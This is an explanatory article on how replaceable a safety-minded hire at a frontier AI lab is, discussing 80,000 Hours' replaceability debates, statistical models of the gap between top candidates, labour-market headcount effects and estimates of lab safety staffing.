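# Replaceability and the counterfactual impact of a safety-minded hire at a frontier AI lab

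## What it means for a safety hire to be replaceable

In discussions of career choice, replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have produced a job's results anyway. Writers on the subject usually use surgeons, charity workers or bankers as examples. The idea also applies to some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI and are deciding whether to work at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A safety-minded hire is a person who takes such a job mainly to reduce that risk. How much they reduce it depends partly on what the lab would have done without them.

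Suppose a researcher who studies how to stop AI systems from deceiving their users has an offer from a frontier AI lab. The researcher's direct impact is what they would visibly do in the job, such as running experiments, catching flaws before a model's release, and perhaps changing how the lab trains its next one. It doesn't account for what would have happened otherwise. Counterfactual impact does, because it is the value of the world in which the researcher takes the job minus the value of the world in which they don't. To estimate it, the researcher has to guess what the lab would do if they declined. The lab may hire the runner-up, who would also run experiments, possibly many of the same ones. Or it may leave the post empty for half a year, or conclude that nobody else is good enough.

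### Surgeons and charity workers

The usual illustration of replaceability comes from medicine. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, restated it in 2015 in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has a counterfactual impact of fewer than 100 lives, because someone else would probably have held the post and performed operations in it if the surgeon had chosen another career. The example leaves open how many fewer lives would have been saved in that case.

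In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the charity chooses its staff well, the next candidate would be slightly less efficient and save nine. The worker therefore makes a difference of one life a week, a tenth of the number they save directly.

The difference can also be negative. Kaufman (2012), in *Replaceability*, imagined a surgeon who saves 4,400 people over a career in which the replacement would have saved 4,000, a gain of 400. A surgeon who saves only 3,600 in the same post causes a net loss of 400 lives. Kaufman added that people tend to overrate their own abilities, so nobody should assume they are the better surgeon.

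Todd later turned the comparison into a ratio. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), a podcast conversation, divides a person's counterfactual impact by their direct impact. A doctor who seems to save 100 lives but really adds ten has a factor of 10 divided by 100, or 0.1. Arden Koehler pointed out that the scale runs backwards from what its name suggests, because a completely replaceable person scores 0 and an irreplaceable one scores 1. The factor is convenient because multiplying it by a person's direct impact gives their counterfactual impact.

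These examples are simple because they assume that the employer fills the post either way and that the candidate who loses out does nothing of comparable value elsewhere. MacAskill conceded in a footnote that real cases can be considerably more complex. Both assumptions are doubtful for a frontier lab, and much of the disagreement about replaceability arises because people make or drop them without saying so.

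### One premise, two opposite conclusions

A person who believes that someone else would do a job anyway may turn down useful work because they think they would add nothing, or justify taking harmful work because they think they would do no harm.

In *The Bittersweetness of Replaceability*, Lila Rieber (2015) describes being discouraged by replaceability. Rieber had planned to save lives as an infectious disease researcher, but after reading about replaceability, decided that the best possible outcome was to displace applicants who were roughly as good. Rieber called this "a gut punch" and finished the degree in a depression, convinced it was now useless. The safety researcher with the lab offer could similarly reason that some of the several hundred applicants must be just as able, so the offer is worth little.

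Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* criticizes the permissive version of the replaceability argument, in which people say that a job in an unethical industry is acceptable because the industry's effect on the world is the same whoever holds the job. An engineer with an offer to help train larger models could similarly argue that the lab will train the models regardless, so they may as well take the salary and learn the field.

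If the premise held completely, it would cancel both the researcher's benefit and the engineer's harm. Someone who counts all the good they would do at a lab but dismisses the harm as replaceable therefore has to explain why the runner-up would do the same harm but not the same good. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, a 2012 post about investment banking, offered such an explanation for bankers who plan to give their money away. It argued that they probably care more about ethics than whoever would otherwise have the job, and so will choose better when the job gives them a choice. Similarly, a safety-minded engineer might be an average programmer but unusually stubborn in objecting to a rushed release. Whether that is true depends on the particular engineer and runner-up, so the premise alone does not establish it.

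### From earning to give to an apology

The argument spread as a case for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. *Why activists should consider making lots of money* (Tomasik, 2006) was the first explicit statement of the case, according to the entry *Brian Tomasik* on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In Tomasik's example, Alice beats ten other applicants to a post as campaign coordinator and feels proud of her work, forgetting that one of the ten would have done good work in her place. At a corporation she would also displace somebody, but that person would probably have given little to charity, so her donations would be almost entirely additional. The essay's current version also lists employers whose direct effects may significantly detract from the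 good the donations do, including companies that speed up AI, so it does not treat replaceability as a general excuse.

MacAskill put the case for earning to give in academic form and, more contentiously, used the same premise of replaceability to defend some careers that many people consider wrong. He guessed that a typical graduate in a lucrative job could fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and that half the benefit of the graduate's own charity work would have happened anyway. On these guesses, the graduate would make 40 times as much difference by donating as by working for the charity (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5). Without replaceability, the figure would still be 20. His estimate of a half is also far from the nine-tenths in his own example of the charity worker, which suggests that estimates of this number were still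 rough.

80,000 Hours' banking post applied the same steps to someone who gives away half their pay, in an income bracket where people donate about 0.4% of what they spend. It cautioned that some harm remains, so nobody should take the job unless they have something fairly good to do with it. The post also assumed that top candidates for such jobs differ only slightly in ability.

Todd doubted the simple comparison from the start. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), he called the comparison with a single replacement the "Simple Analysis" and criticised it because a displaced candidate goes on to displace someone else, but the public version of the argument stayed simple. In July 2015 Todd wrote that 80,000 Hours had sometimes been misleading in suggesting that a person's direct impact is typically almost nothing once they account for their replacement,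 and in using this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He apologised, and worried that the idea had put some people off high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

Todd described the two conclusions above as misuses of the replaceability argument. People used it to ignore either the direct harm of a job or its direct benefit. He argued that both errors mistake "less" for "almost none". The argument shows that counterfactual impact is smaller than direct impact, but not by how much. If the reduction is a half, the remaining half of a large benefit or harm is still large.

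Todd gave several reasons to think that the reduction is often modest. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, so the person may not be replaceable at all. The person who receives the offer is the top candidate and is likely to do better than the next one, perhaps much better, since organisations often say that they struggle to hire. If there is a runner-up, that person is free to do something useful elsewhere. For harmful jobs, Todd added that most moral theories outside consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter) forbid harming someone even if another person would otherwise have done so, and that such work can damage a person's character and reputation.

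The evidence for this was thin. It consisted of arguments and employers' remarks about recruiting, and it contradicted what 80,000 Hours had assumed three years earlier about the gap between top candidates in banking. Todd described the typical importance of replaceability as highly uncertain. In the 2020 conversation he guessed that supply and demand reduce a person's impact by about half on average, a figure that Koehler called suspiciously convenient. Todd still thought replaceability was a valid but relatively weak argument for earning to give. MacAskill's support for earning to give had also narrowed by then. An Oxford Uehiro Centre blog reported that he now recommended it to only a "small proportion" of people.

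People continued to misuse replaceability as a reason to turn down jobs after the apology. In September 2023 Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, included turning down a role for fear of being replaceable among ten common career mistakes he discussed in an interview for the organisation. Replaceability was also being misused to justify harmful work in the AI industry. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) considers the claim that slightly harmful work at a lab makes no difference because so many people apply. It replies that an offer is itself a reason to think the person would do the work better than the next candidate, and so do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, so an extra able person means more work gets done.

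### The jobs a lab offers

What the runner-up would have done depends heavily on the job. Safety roles are those whose stated purpose is to make AI systems safe. They include alignment research, which aims to make models do what people intend, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Evaluations staff test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. Policy staff write the company's rules for releasing models safely, often called responsible scaling policies, or deal with governments. Security staff guard against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

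General engineers build and maintain the software everyone else relies on, so their effect depends on what the lab uses it for. Capabilities roles are jobs that mainly make the models more powerful or bring them to market sooner. They include research on larger training runs and better model designs, as well as sales, marketing and fundraising. 80,000 Hours judges that the vast majority of jobs at frontier labs mainly speed up progress in this way. It has also heard of labs encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other positions, so it makes sense to assess the job in the contract rather than the one applied for.

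Work done under a safety job title can have bad effects as well as good ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came out of alignment research and arguably sped up the whole field. This complicates Todd's point about halves, which works neatly only if the same fraction applies to everything a person does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hire would do 10 units of good through safety work and 6 units of harm through faster progress, for a net impact of 4. If the runner-up would have done 8 units of good and 1 of harm, for a net impact of 7, the hire's counterfactual impact is minus 3. If the runner-up would instead have done 2 units of good and 6 of harm, the hire's counterfactual impact is plus 8, twice their net direct impact.

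### The quantities that decide the answer

80,000 Hours suggested in 2015 that candidates ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. The answer would help them estimate some of the following quantities but would be of little help with others.

- The performance gap is how much more good, or less harm, the hire would do in the post than the runner-up.
- The headcount effect is the expected number of extra people the lab employs because one person accepts, somewhere between 0 and 1.
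- The value of the displaced candidate's next job counts too, along with the displacement chain, the series of moves that follows if that candidate pushes someone else out in turn.
- The marginal value of the work is what one more person doing it achieves, which can be far less than the average in a large team and more than the average in a very small one.
- The wider effects are what one acceptance does to later recruiting, to rival labs and to safety work outside the labs.
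- The opportunity cost is the counterfactual impact the person would have had in the best alternative they gave up.

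## How much better the hire is than the next candidate

Even when several hundred people apply for a safety role, the next-best candidate may not be nearly as good as the person hired. A larger pool is more likely to include someone close to the best applicant, but it is also more likely to include one exceptional person far ahead of everyone else. Which effect is stronger depends on how much ability varies among the best applicants.

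### The 2019 hiring model

The 2019 80,000 Hours post *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* compared the two effects using a spreadsheet model. The model draws imaginary applicants at random, ranks them by how productive they would be in the job, and records the gap between the top two. It repeats this for pools of different sizes, under two assumptions about how productivity varies.

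The first assumption is that candidates' ability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes height, where no adult is ten times as tall as another. As more people apply, the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up shrinks, which makes the best candidate easier to replace. The gap levels off at around 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people spread around the average), so losing the first choice is usually a modest setback.

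The second assumption is a log-normal distribution, which looks more like incomes or academic citations, where most people have little and a few have a great deal. The spreadsheet generates it by raising *e* to the power of a normally distributed score. Under this assumption, the gap between the best and second-best applicants grows as more people apply, so it is larger among 1,000 applicants than among ten.

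This result depends on sigma, the standard deviation of the underlying score, which controls how much better the best people are than the rest. The main version of the model sets sigma at 1. When 80,000 Hours lowered it to 0.4, the gap stayed the same however many people applied. 80,000 Hours was highly unsure whether the analysis holds in practice, but the model does show that a job can be very competitive without the top candidate being easy to replace.

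### Calculating the gap

A formula gives the average gap without any random draws. Suppose n people apply, and F(x) is the probability that any one of them has productivity below x. A level x lies between the best and second-best applicants when exactly one person is above it and the other n − 1 are below. The probability of that is n × F(x)^(n−1) × (1 − F(x)). Adding this up over every possible level gives the average distance between the two:

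expected gap = n ∫ F(x)^(n−1) (1 − F(x)) dx

The table applies the formula to three pool sizes. The log-normal gaps are in units of the median applicant's output, and the percentages give each gap as a share of the best applicant's expected output.

| Applicants | Normal | Log-normal, sigma 1 | Log-normal, sigma 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 standard deviations | 2.58 (46%) | 0.39 (20%) |
| 100 | 0.36 standard deviations | 4.59 (34%) | 0.39 (14%) |
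| 1,000 | 0.29 standard deviations | 7.59 (28%) | 0.42 (11%) |

A bigger pool makes the top candidate less replaceable in absolute terms, but not as a share of their output. With sigma at 1, the gap in output between the best applicant and the runner-up almost triples as the pool grows from 10 to 1,000 applicants. But the runner-up's output also rises from 54% of the best applicant's to 72%, so the ratio of counterfactual to direct impact that Todd used falls from 0.46 to 0.28. Someone deciding whether to accept a job should care mainly about the absolute gap.

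If ability follows an exponential distribution, the formula gives the same gap between the hire and the next candidate for any pool size n. If very able people are more common than in an exponential distribution, the gap eventually grows with the pool, and if they are rarer, it shrinks. For a log-normal distribution with sigma at 0.4, the gap is nearly constant across pools of about this size.

The statistician Francis Galton studied a version of this problem in 1902, when he asked how a competition should divide its prize money between first and second place. The answer depends on how far apart the leading competitors usually are. For 100 competitors and a normal distribution, Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* gives an average gap of 0.360 standard deviations between first and second place and 0.202 between second and third. It puts the gap between 50th and 51st at about a tenth of the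 gap between first and second. So even in a normal distribution, neighboring competitors are much further apart at the top than in the middle.

### Hiring several people at once

The model covers a single post, but a growing lab may hire several people from the same pool. Suppose it makes offers to the best k applicants, and the one ranked j declines. The others still join, and the lab makes one more offer, to number k + 1. A strong candidate's replacement is therefore the best person the lab would otherwise have rejected, rather than the person ranked just below the candidate.

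The number of posts being filled can make a large difference. If a lab hires the best ten of 100 applicants and ability is normally distributed, losing the best hire and taking the next candidate lowers the group's total ability by 1.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 if there were only one post. Losing the tenth lowers it by only 0.06. The average over all ten is about 0.48, so members of the group are on average harder to replace than someone hired for a single post. If output is instead log-normally distributed with sigma at 1, losing the best of the ten reduces the lab's output by about ten times that of the median applicant.

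80,000 Hours described an organisation that was hiring ten people at once and found it hard to choose between many similar candidates. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second, so we would expect the choice at the cutoff to be difficult. Gaps also narrow quickly down the list in a normal distribution. R-bloggers' *maximal spacing around order statistics* describes a result that, in very large samples, the gap below rank j is roughly 1/j of the top gap. But difficulty choosing the last hire is little evidence of how much worse off the organisation would be without its first choice.

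Candidates rarely know their rank, but an offer from a waiting list suggests they are near the cutoff, and having several teams compete to hire them suggests they are well above it. The calculation also assumes that the ten posts are interchangeable and that the lab fills the vacancy.

### How unequal people are at work

Setting sigma at 1 is a strong assumption, because it implies that the standard deviation of output is about 131% of the average. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, found much less variation in most work. After correcting for measurement error and for employers having already selected the workers, they estimated the standard deviation at about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in highly complex ones. Output varied considerably more in sales jobs.

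The 48% figure corresponds to a sigma of about 0.46, close to the value at which the gap stops growing with the number of applicants. With 100 applicants, the gap between first and second would be about 16% of the best applicant's output under a log-normal distribution and about 8% under a normal one. Both are real differences, but much smaller than the 34% in the main version of the model.

Other research suggests that performance is much more unequal. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested whether a normal distribution or a power law better fitted the results of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples. A power law usually allows for more extreme performers than a log-normal distribution does. Their largest study counted the articles that 490,185 researchers had published in the top five journals of 54 academic fields over nine and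 a half years. The power law fitted better than the normal distribution in every field.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that much of this inequality came from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They argued that a fair measure must, among other things, include the full range of performers, combine several kinds of behaviour and compare people in similar jobs. When they used measures closer to these standards, a normal distribution fitted better. The study of researchers is open to this objection because it included only people who had published at least one article in a leading journal, so it left out everyone who had tried to publish in one and failed.

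O'Boyle and Aguinis excluded supervisors' ratings because employers often train or instruct managers to spread their ratings along a bell curve. Chambers (2016) found that a normal distribution fitted managers' ratings best, whereas objective measures were closer to an exponential one. A normal curve in a company's appraisals is therefore weak evidence that its staff's performance varies as little as the curve suggests.

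The important question for replaceability is how much of the inequality an employer could have predicted. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of a research review by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, points out that a lottery has extremely unequal results even though every ticket has the same chance. If a researcher became famous because one of several equally promising projects happened to work, the runner-up might have had the same luck in the same post. Citations also exaggerate differences, because researchers tend to cite papers already well known.

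The review found that in many ordinary jobs the top 10% of workers produce about a quarter of all output. In more unequal fields, such as science and start-ups, their share ranges from a third to almost all of it. The assumed log-normal distribution, with a sigma of 1, would give them 39%, which is plausible for past results in research but high for most jobs. Daniel and Todd's evidence that such differences are partly predictable is clearest in science. For example, scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, predict later publications. Todd guessed that future output will still be very unequal in some important fields, but usually less so than past results suggest.

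The structure of a job may help explain the difference. If abilities such as technical skill, judgment and persistence multiply each other, someone who is moderately better at each can be far better overall. The same is true if a project has many steps and one mistake ruins it. If the abilities or steps add up instead, people differ less. The multiplying case probably describes leading a new line of alignment research better than it describes running an established set of tests. None of these studies measured staff at AI labs, so any value of sigma for a safety role is a guess.

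### Mistakes in choosing and limits on who applies

The model also assumes that the employer knows exactly how good each applicant would be. Real employers rely on interviews, test tasks and references, and they often rank people wrongly. Psychologists measure the accuracy of a selection method by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance. Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* describes a validity of 0.40 as high by real-world standards. Schmidt (1998) explains that a method's practical value is directly proportional to its validity.

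If scores and performance are both normally distributed, the expected difference in performance is the difference in scores multiplied by the validity. With 100 applicants and a validity of 0.40, the expected gap between the top two is 0.36 standard deviations in scores but 0.14 in performance. In a highly complex job, that would be about 7% of an average worker's output. The first choice would turn out better than the second only about 54% of the time.

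80,000 Hours reached a similar conclusion when it added random errors to its own model and the gaps shrank. This weakens its argument, described earlier, that an offer is evidence that a person would do the work better than the next candidate. The argument holds on average, but for a single post it may be only slightly better than a coin toss. It is stronger for someone near the top of a large group of hires. Even with a validity of 0.40, losing the top-ranked person in the earlier example of ten hires would mean an average loss of about 0.5 standard deviations for the lab. Labs that use long work trials may also judge candidates more accurately than a validity of 0.40 implies.

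The gap between the hire and the next candidate also depends on who applies. 80,000 Hours noted that people who would be very bad at a job probably don't apply, and neither do people who are good enough for a more senior one. If only weak candidates stay away, the best two applicants are the same as they would have been in a much larger pool. Galton made this point about competitions, and Pearson illustrated it with the Derby, where the first two horses are the best of all the potential runners, not only of those that ran. If the strongest candidates stay away, the people who would have stood out are missing and the gap is likely to be smaller.

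A crowded pool makes the top candidate easy to replace if everyone who clears the hiring bar falls within a narrow range. If their abilities are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the average gap between one candidate and the next is the same at the top as anywhere else, a property that *Spacings Around An Order Statistic* (2017) uses as its starting point. With n applicants, the average gap is 1/(n + 1) of the range, or about 9% for ten applicants, 1% for 100 and 0.1% for 1,000. Abilities could fall within a narrow range in a job with a natural ceiling, where careful people all do about equally well. Differences between candidates can also shrink over time if a lab hires faster than its pool of plausible applicants grows, because it takes the best people first.

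### What employers say they would lose

Another way to estimate the gap is to ask employers. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked leaders of organisations that support the effective altruism movement how much money they would need to receive to be indifferent between hiring their first choice and their second in a typical round. The average answer was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. A few very large answers raised these averages, and the medians were $50,000 and $225,000.

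Respondents also estimated how much money would make up for leaving the post empty, averaging $272,222 for a junior post and $1,450,000 for a senior one. On these averages, the first choice's advantage over the second is about a third of the value of filling the post. The median ratios imply a smaller advantage, about a fifth for junior posts and a quarter for senior ones, but this is still more than the 8% to 16% that the research on complex jobs implies.

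These answers are probably too high, or at least unreliable. Only 25 people took part in the forum survey, and they had 30 minutes for all of its questions, some of which they found hard to understand. Their answers about the value of a hire typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Rethink Priorities cautioned that this spread may partly reflect confusion, although organisations in different circumstances may also value a hire differently.

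Employers can also rarely find out whether they are right, because they almost never see how the runner-up would have done in the job. They may be comparing the first choice's achievements with a vague idea of someone they met a few times. Taken literally, an advantage of a third means an employer would be as happy with the first choice working two-thirds of the time as with the second choice working full-time. That may be true of an unusual research post, but it's hard to believe of most junior jobs.

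Money can also be a misleading measure of a hire's value, because an organisation that doesn't know how to spend more donations may name a huge sum for a hire it values only modestly. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018) made this point while trying to explain why leaders who said they would give up millions of dollars in donations to keep a recent senior hire were not hiring faster. The earlier surveys that produced such sums are also a poor guide to replaceability, because they asked about losing an existing employee for three years and did not adjust for the replacement.

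The surveys are also about small non-profits. A frontier lab can pay much more, so it may attract a stronger second choice. But some safety work needs a combination of skills that few people have. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, reported that employers struggled to find excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. A post that requires two of these might have 500 applicants but only ten who could do it. The formula should then use ten, which gives an expected gap of 0.54 standard deviations under a normal distribution, compared with about 0.3 for all 500.

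## Whether the lab gains a person or only fills a post

The runner-up's ability matters only if the lab would hire the runner-up. If the lab would instead leave the post empty, the team loses everything the first choice would have done. The headcount effect is 0 if the lab would fill the post anyway and 1 if it would leave it empty.

Suppose the runner-up would do 90% as much work as the hire. If the headcount effect is 0, the hire adds 10% of their output to the lab. At 0.5 they add 55%, and at 1 they add all of it. In general, if h is the headcount effect and r is the runner-up's output as a share of the hire's, the hire adds a fraction 1 − r(1 − h) of their output. When the candidates are closely matched, this fraction is close to h.

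### Three models of hiring

In the simplest model, the number of posts is fixed. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, published by 80,000 Hours, gives the example of training places for doctors and barristers in Britain, where the number each year is nearly fixed. An extra applicant doesn't add a place, so the headcount effect is 0. The effect is also 0 if a minimum wage or union agreement keeps pay so high that more people want the jobs than employers will hire. A safety team at an AI lab fits this model if it has approval for six researchers and can easily find six.

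Under threshold hiring, an employer offers a job to everyone who clears a quality bar. There is no runner-up, because anyone else good enough would already have an offer, so the headcount effect is close to 1. Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes the trading firm Jane Street this way. The firm doesn't turn anyone away because someone else joined, and if a person declines its offer, it ends up one person smaller.

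In a competitive labour market, a newcomer raises total employment by less than one job, on average. One more person willing to do the work lets employers pay slightly less, so they offer more jobs, and some other workers choose to do something else. The demand elasticity, e_d, is the percentage by which the number of jobs on offer rises when pay falls by 1%. The supply elasticity, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do those jobs falls when pay falls by 1%.

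Take a market with N jobs in which the newcomer causes pay to fall by x%. Employers add N × e_d × x/100 jobs, and N × e_s × x/100 other people drop out. Pay stops falling when these two numbers add up to one, because the market has then made room for the newcomer. The part that comes from new jobs is:

headcount effect = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

| Market | e_d | e_s | Extra jobs | Other people who drop out |
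|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal elasticities | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Elastic demand | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Elastic supply | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The headcount effect depends only on the ratio of the elasticities. Fixed posts and threshold hiring are the extreme cases of the formula. With fixed posts, employers never change the number of jobs, so e_d and the headcount effect are both 0. With threshold hiring, they would take any number of good people at current pay, so e_d is infinite and the headcount effect is 1.

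O'Keeffe-O'Donovan says the formula gives an average, so it can be applied to one person even though no employer changes its pay because of a single applicant. Most newcomers change nothing, but occasionally one leads an employer to create a job. If 1,000 extra applicants would lead to 500 extra jobs, each of them creates half a job in expectation.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes many competing employers, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. The headcount effect can be smaller where a few employers have the power to set pay, although O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expected it to be slightly larger. With straight-line supply and demand curves of equal steepness, a single employer that pays everyone the same wage creates a third of a job for each newcomer, compared with half a job in a competitive market. The newcomer makes hiring cheaper, but each further hire means raising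 pay for the whole workforce, so the employer adds fewer jobs than competing employers would.

The formula also assumes that the hire enters the market from outside. A researcher choosing between two labs is in the market either way, so their choice mostly affects which lab is short of a person.

### Estimates for different kinds of work

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought that no single number would suit every job and offered tentative estimates for several.

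| Kind of work | Example | Extra jobs per newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| A capped number of places | Medical school, barristers' training | About 0 |
| Skills that transfer easily to other industries | Banking, consultancy | Under 0.5 |
| Long training for one profession | Qualified doctors | About 0.5 |
| Work that people strongly prefer to other jobs | Charities | 0.5 to 1 |
| Highly specialised posts | GiveWell, which evaluates charities | Close to 1 |

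Bankers can move to accountancy or consulting when pay falls, so the supply of bankers is elastic and a newcomer mostly displaces others. People who want to work for a charity are less likely to leave over a small pay cut, so a newcomer there displaces fewer people and adds more new jobs. GiveWell had said openly that it struggled to find people who met its criteria, so the market model fits it poorly.

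These estimates rest on reasoning about each industry and very little measurement. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites one study of Norwegian teachers that estimated the elasticity of supply to an individual school at 1.4. Two studies of nurses estimated the elasticity for an individual hospital at 1.3 to 3.8 and at 0.1, so even the low end of one estimate is 13 times the other. Benjamin Todd, commenting on Kuhn's post, gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets. Given how much the estimates for nurses differ, we shouldn't expect a precise figure for alignment researchers.

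The same reasoning gives mixed results for safety roles. Many of the people who want these jobs care about the work itself, as charity workers do, which makes supply inelastic and pushes the headcount effect above a half. But O'Keeffe-O'Donovan suspected that demand is also inelastic wherever an employer depends on specialised knowledge, because it can't easily replace staff with something else, and this pushes the effect back down. If both elasticities are low and roughly equal, the effect is about a half, as it is for doctors. It is probably lower for general engineers at a lab, because many technology companies want their skills.

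### Whether the hiring bar stays where it is

Kuhn gave three reasons for taking threshold hiring at face value. Technical talent may be so scarce that raising pay would attract hardly anyone. Allocating resources well is difficult, and firms with high profit margins are under less pressure to correct their mistakes. And even if threshold hiring is irrational, job seekers should base their decisions on what firms actually do.

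Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Kuhn's post by asking how the firm had set its hiring threshold. A firm wants to hire anyone who will bring in more than they cost. As more people enter an industry, each new person brings in a little less, so firms gradually raise their thresholds, and they lower them when people leave. Every firm can then truthfully report that it hires everyone who is good enough, while the industry behaves as the elasticity formula predicts.

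Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people meet the labs' hiring standard this year and then one more strong candidate appears. The labs hire all 101, so the immediate effect is one extra hire. If the labs respond by raising that standard slightly and hire 0.4 fewer people next year than they otherwise would have, the lasting effect is 0.6 extra hires. Anyone who expects the next year or two to be decisive for AI safety should give more weight to the immediate effect.

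Christiano's argument is convincing for a trading firm, where each hire has to pay for themselves. It's less clear what it implies for a safety team, because alignment researchers mostly don't bring in revenue that the lab could compare with their salaries. If the leadership wants as much good safety research as it can get, the hiring bar may barely rise when one more person joins. If it wants only enough to satisfy regulators and its own staff, each hire fills part of an unofficial quota, and the headcount effect could be close to 0 even though the team believes it is hiring everyone good enough.

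Kuhn had also argued that labour markets are too opaque for anyone to work out the counterfactual reliably. Christiano agreed that they are opaque but did not think this justified assuming that joining a firm makes it one person larger. Without better information, he would use elasticities. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan took a position between the two, expecting threshold hiring to be rare in entry-level jobs and more plausible in senior or specialised ones.

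### How many safety staff the labs employ

The size of the labs' safety teams is some indication of how many posts their leaders want. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

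Mentat cautions that the count leaves "safety role" undefined, although alignment research, policy and the moderation of harmful content are very different jobs. The definition can change the count severalfold. A rough count from September 2025, limited to teams working full-time on technical safety research, found about 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Counts also go out of date quickly. A former researcher interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) had left by August 2024.

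The differences between labs may be more informative than the total. Mentat puts the safety staff at about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. Both companies can recruit from the same pool of researchers, so a shortage of candidates can't easily explain a gap that large. Some safety-minded people may refuse to work for xAI, but the more likely explanation is that its leadership has not wanted a large team. At a lab like that, an excellent applicant adds to the safety staff only by persuading the leadership to create a post.

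At labs that want safety teams, rapid growth makes a strictly fixed number of safety posts unlikely. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information put Anthropic's staff at around 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. Mentat cites a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during 2026. If safety staff kept their share, OpenAI would need almost 200 more of them within a year. Their share could fall, however, if the growth came mostly from other roles, such as sales.

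Job advertisements suggest that much of the growth is in sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the labs' open roles in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of the roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, including about 50 in research. Only some of those 50 would be safety roles, and Denain and Hutcheson do not say how many.

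They also warn that a single advertisement may lead to one hire, ten hires or none. This matters for the headcount effect because a lab that keeps one advertisement open and hires ten people through it is probably using a threshold, while a lab that takes it down after one hire probably had one post to fill. An applicant can sometimes tell which, because Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. If a role has been open for months, the lab probably either wants several people or has not found an acceptable one, and both possibilities suggest a high headcount effect.

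The wider field has also grown, from about 400 people working full-time on AI safety in 2022 to about 1,100 in September 2025, inside and outside the labs. Employers may have created jobs because good candidates appeared, or candidates may have appeared because employers were hiring, so this growth does not show that new candidates create jobs. To separate the two explanations, an economist would need a change in the number of candidates that was unrelated to demand. The expansion of training programmes is not a clean example, because funders expand them partly in response to hiring.

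### What stops a safety team from growing

Money is probably not the main limit at Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power and had an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion.

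Safety researchers are cheap by comparison. Anthropic pays its safety research fellows $3,850 a week and gives each of them about $15,000 of computing power a month, which would come to roughly $380,000 per person over a full year. A hundred more fellows would cost $38 million, or about 0.03% of the company's cash. Permanent staff may cost several times as much, but Anthropic could still afford them.

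Pay matters more in the competition for well-known researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading AI researchers had far outpaced supply. Google DeepMind was reportedly using contracts that barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months. A lab that loses a sought-after candidate can try to outbid a rival for somebody else, so supply is more elastic for one lab than for all the labs together. The lab that made the offer could end up with nearly the same headcount, even though the labs as a group end up almost a full person short. This evidence mostly concerns elite AI researchers in general, so the competition for safety specialists may be less intense.

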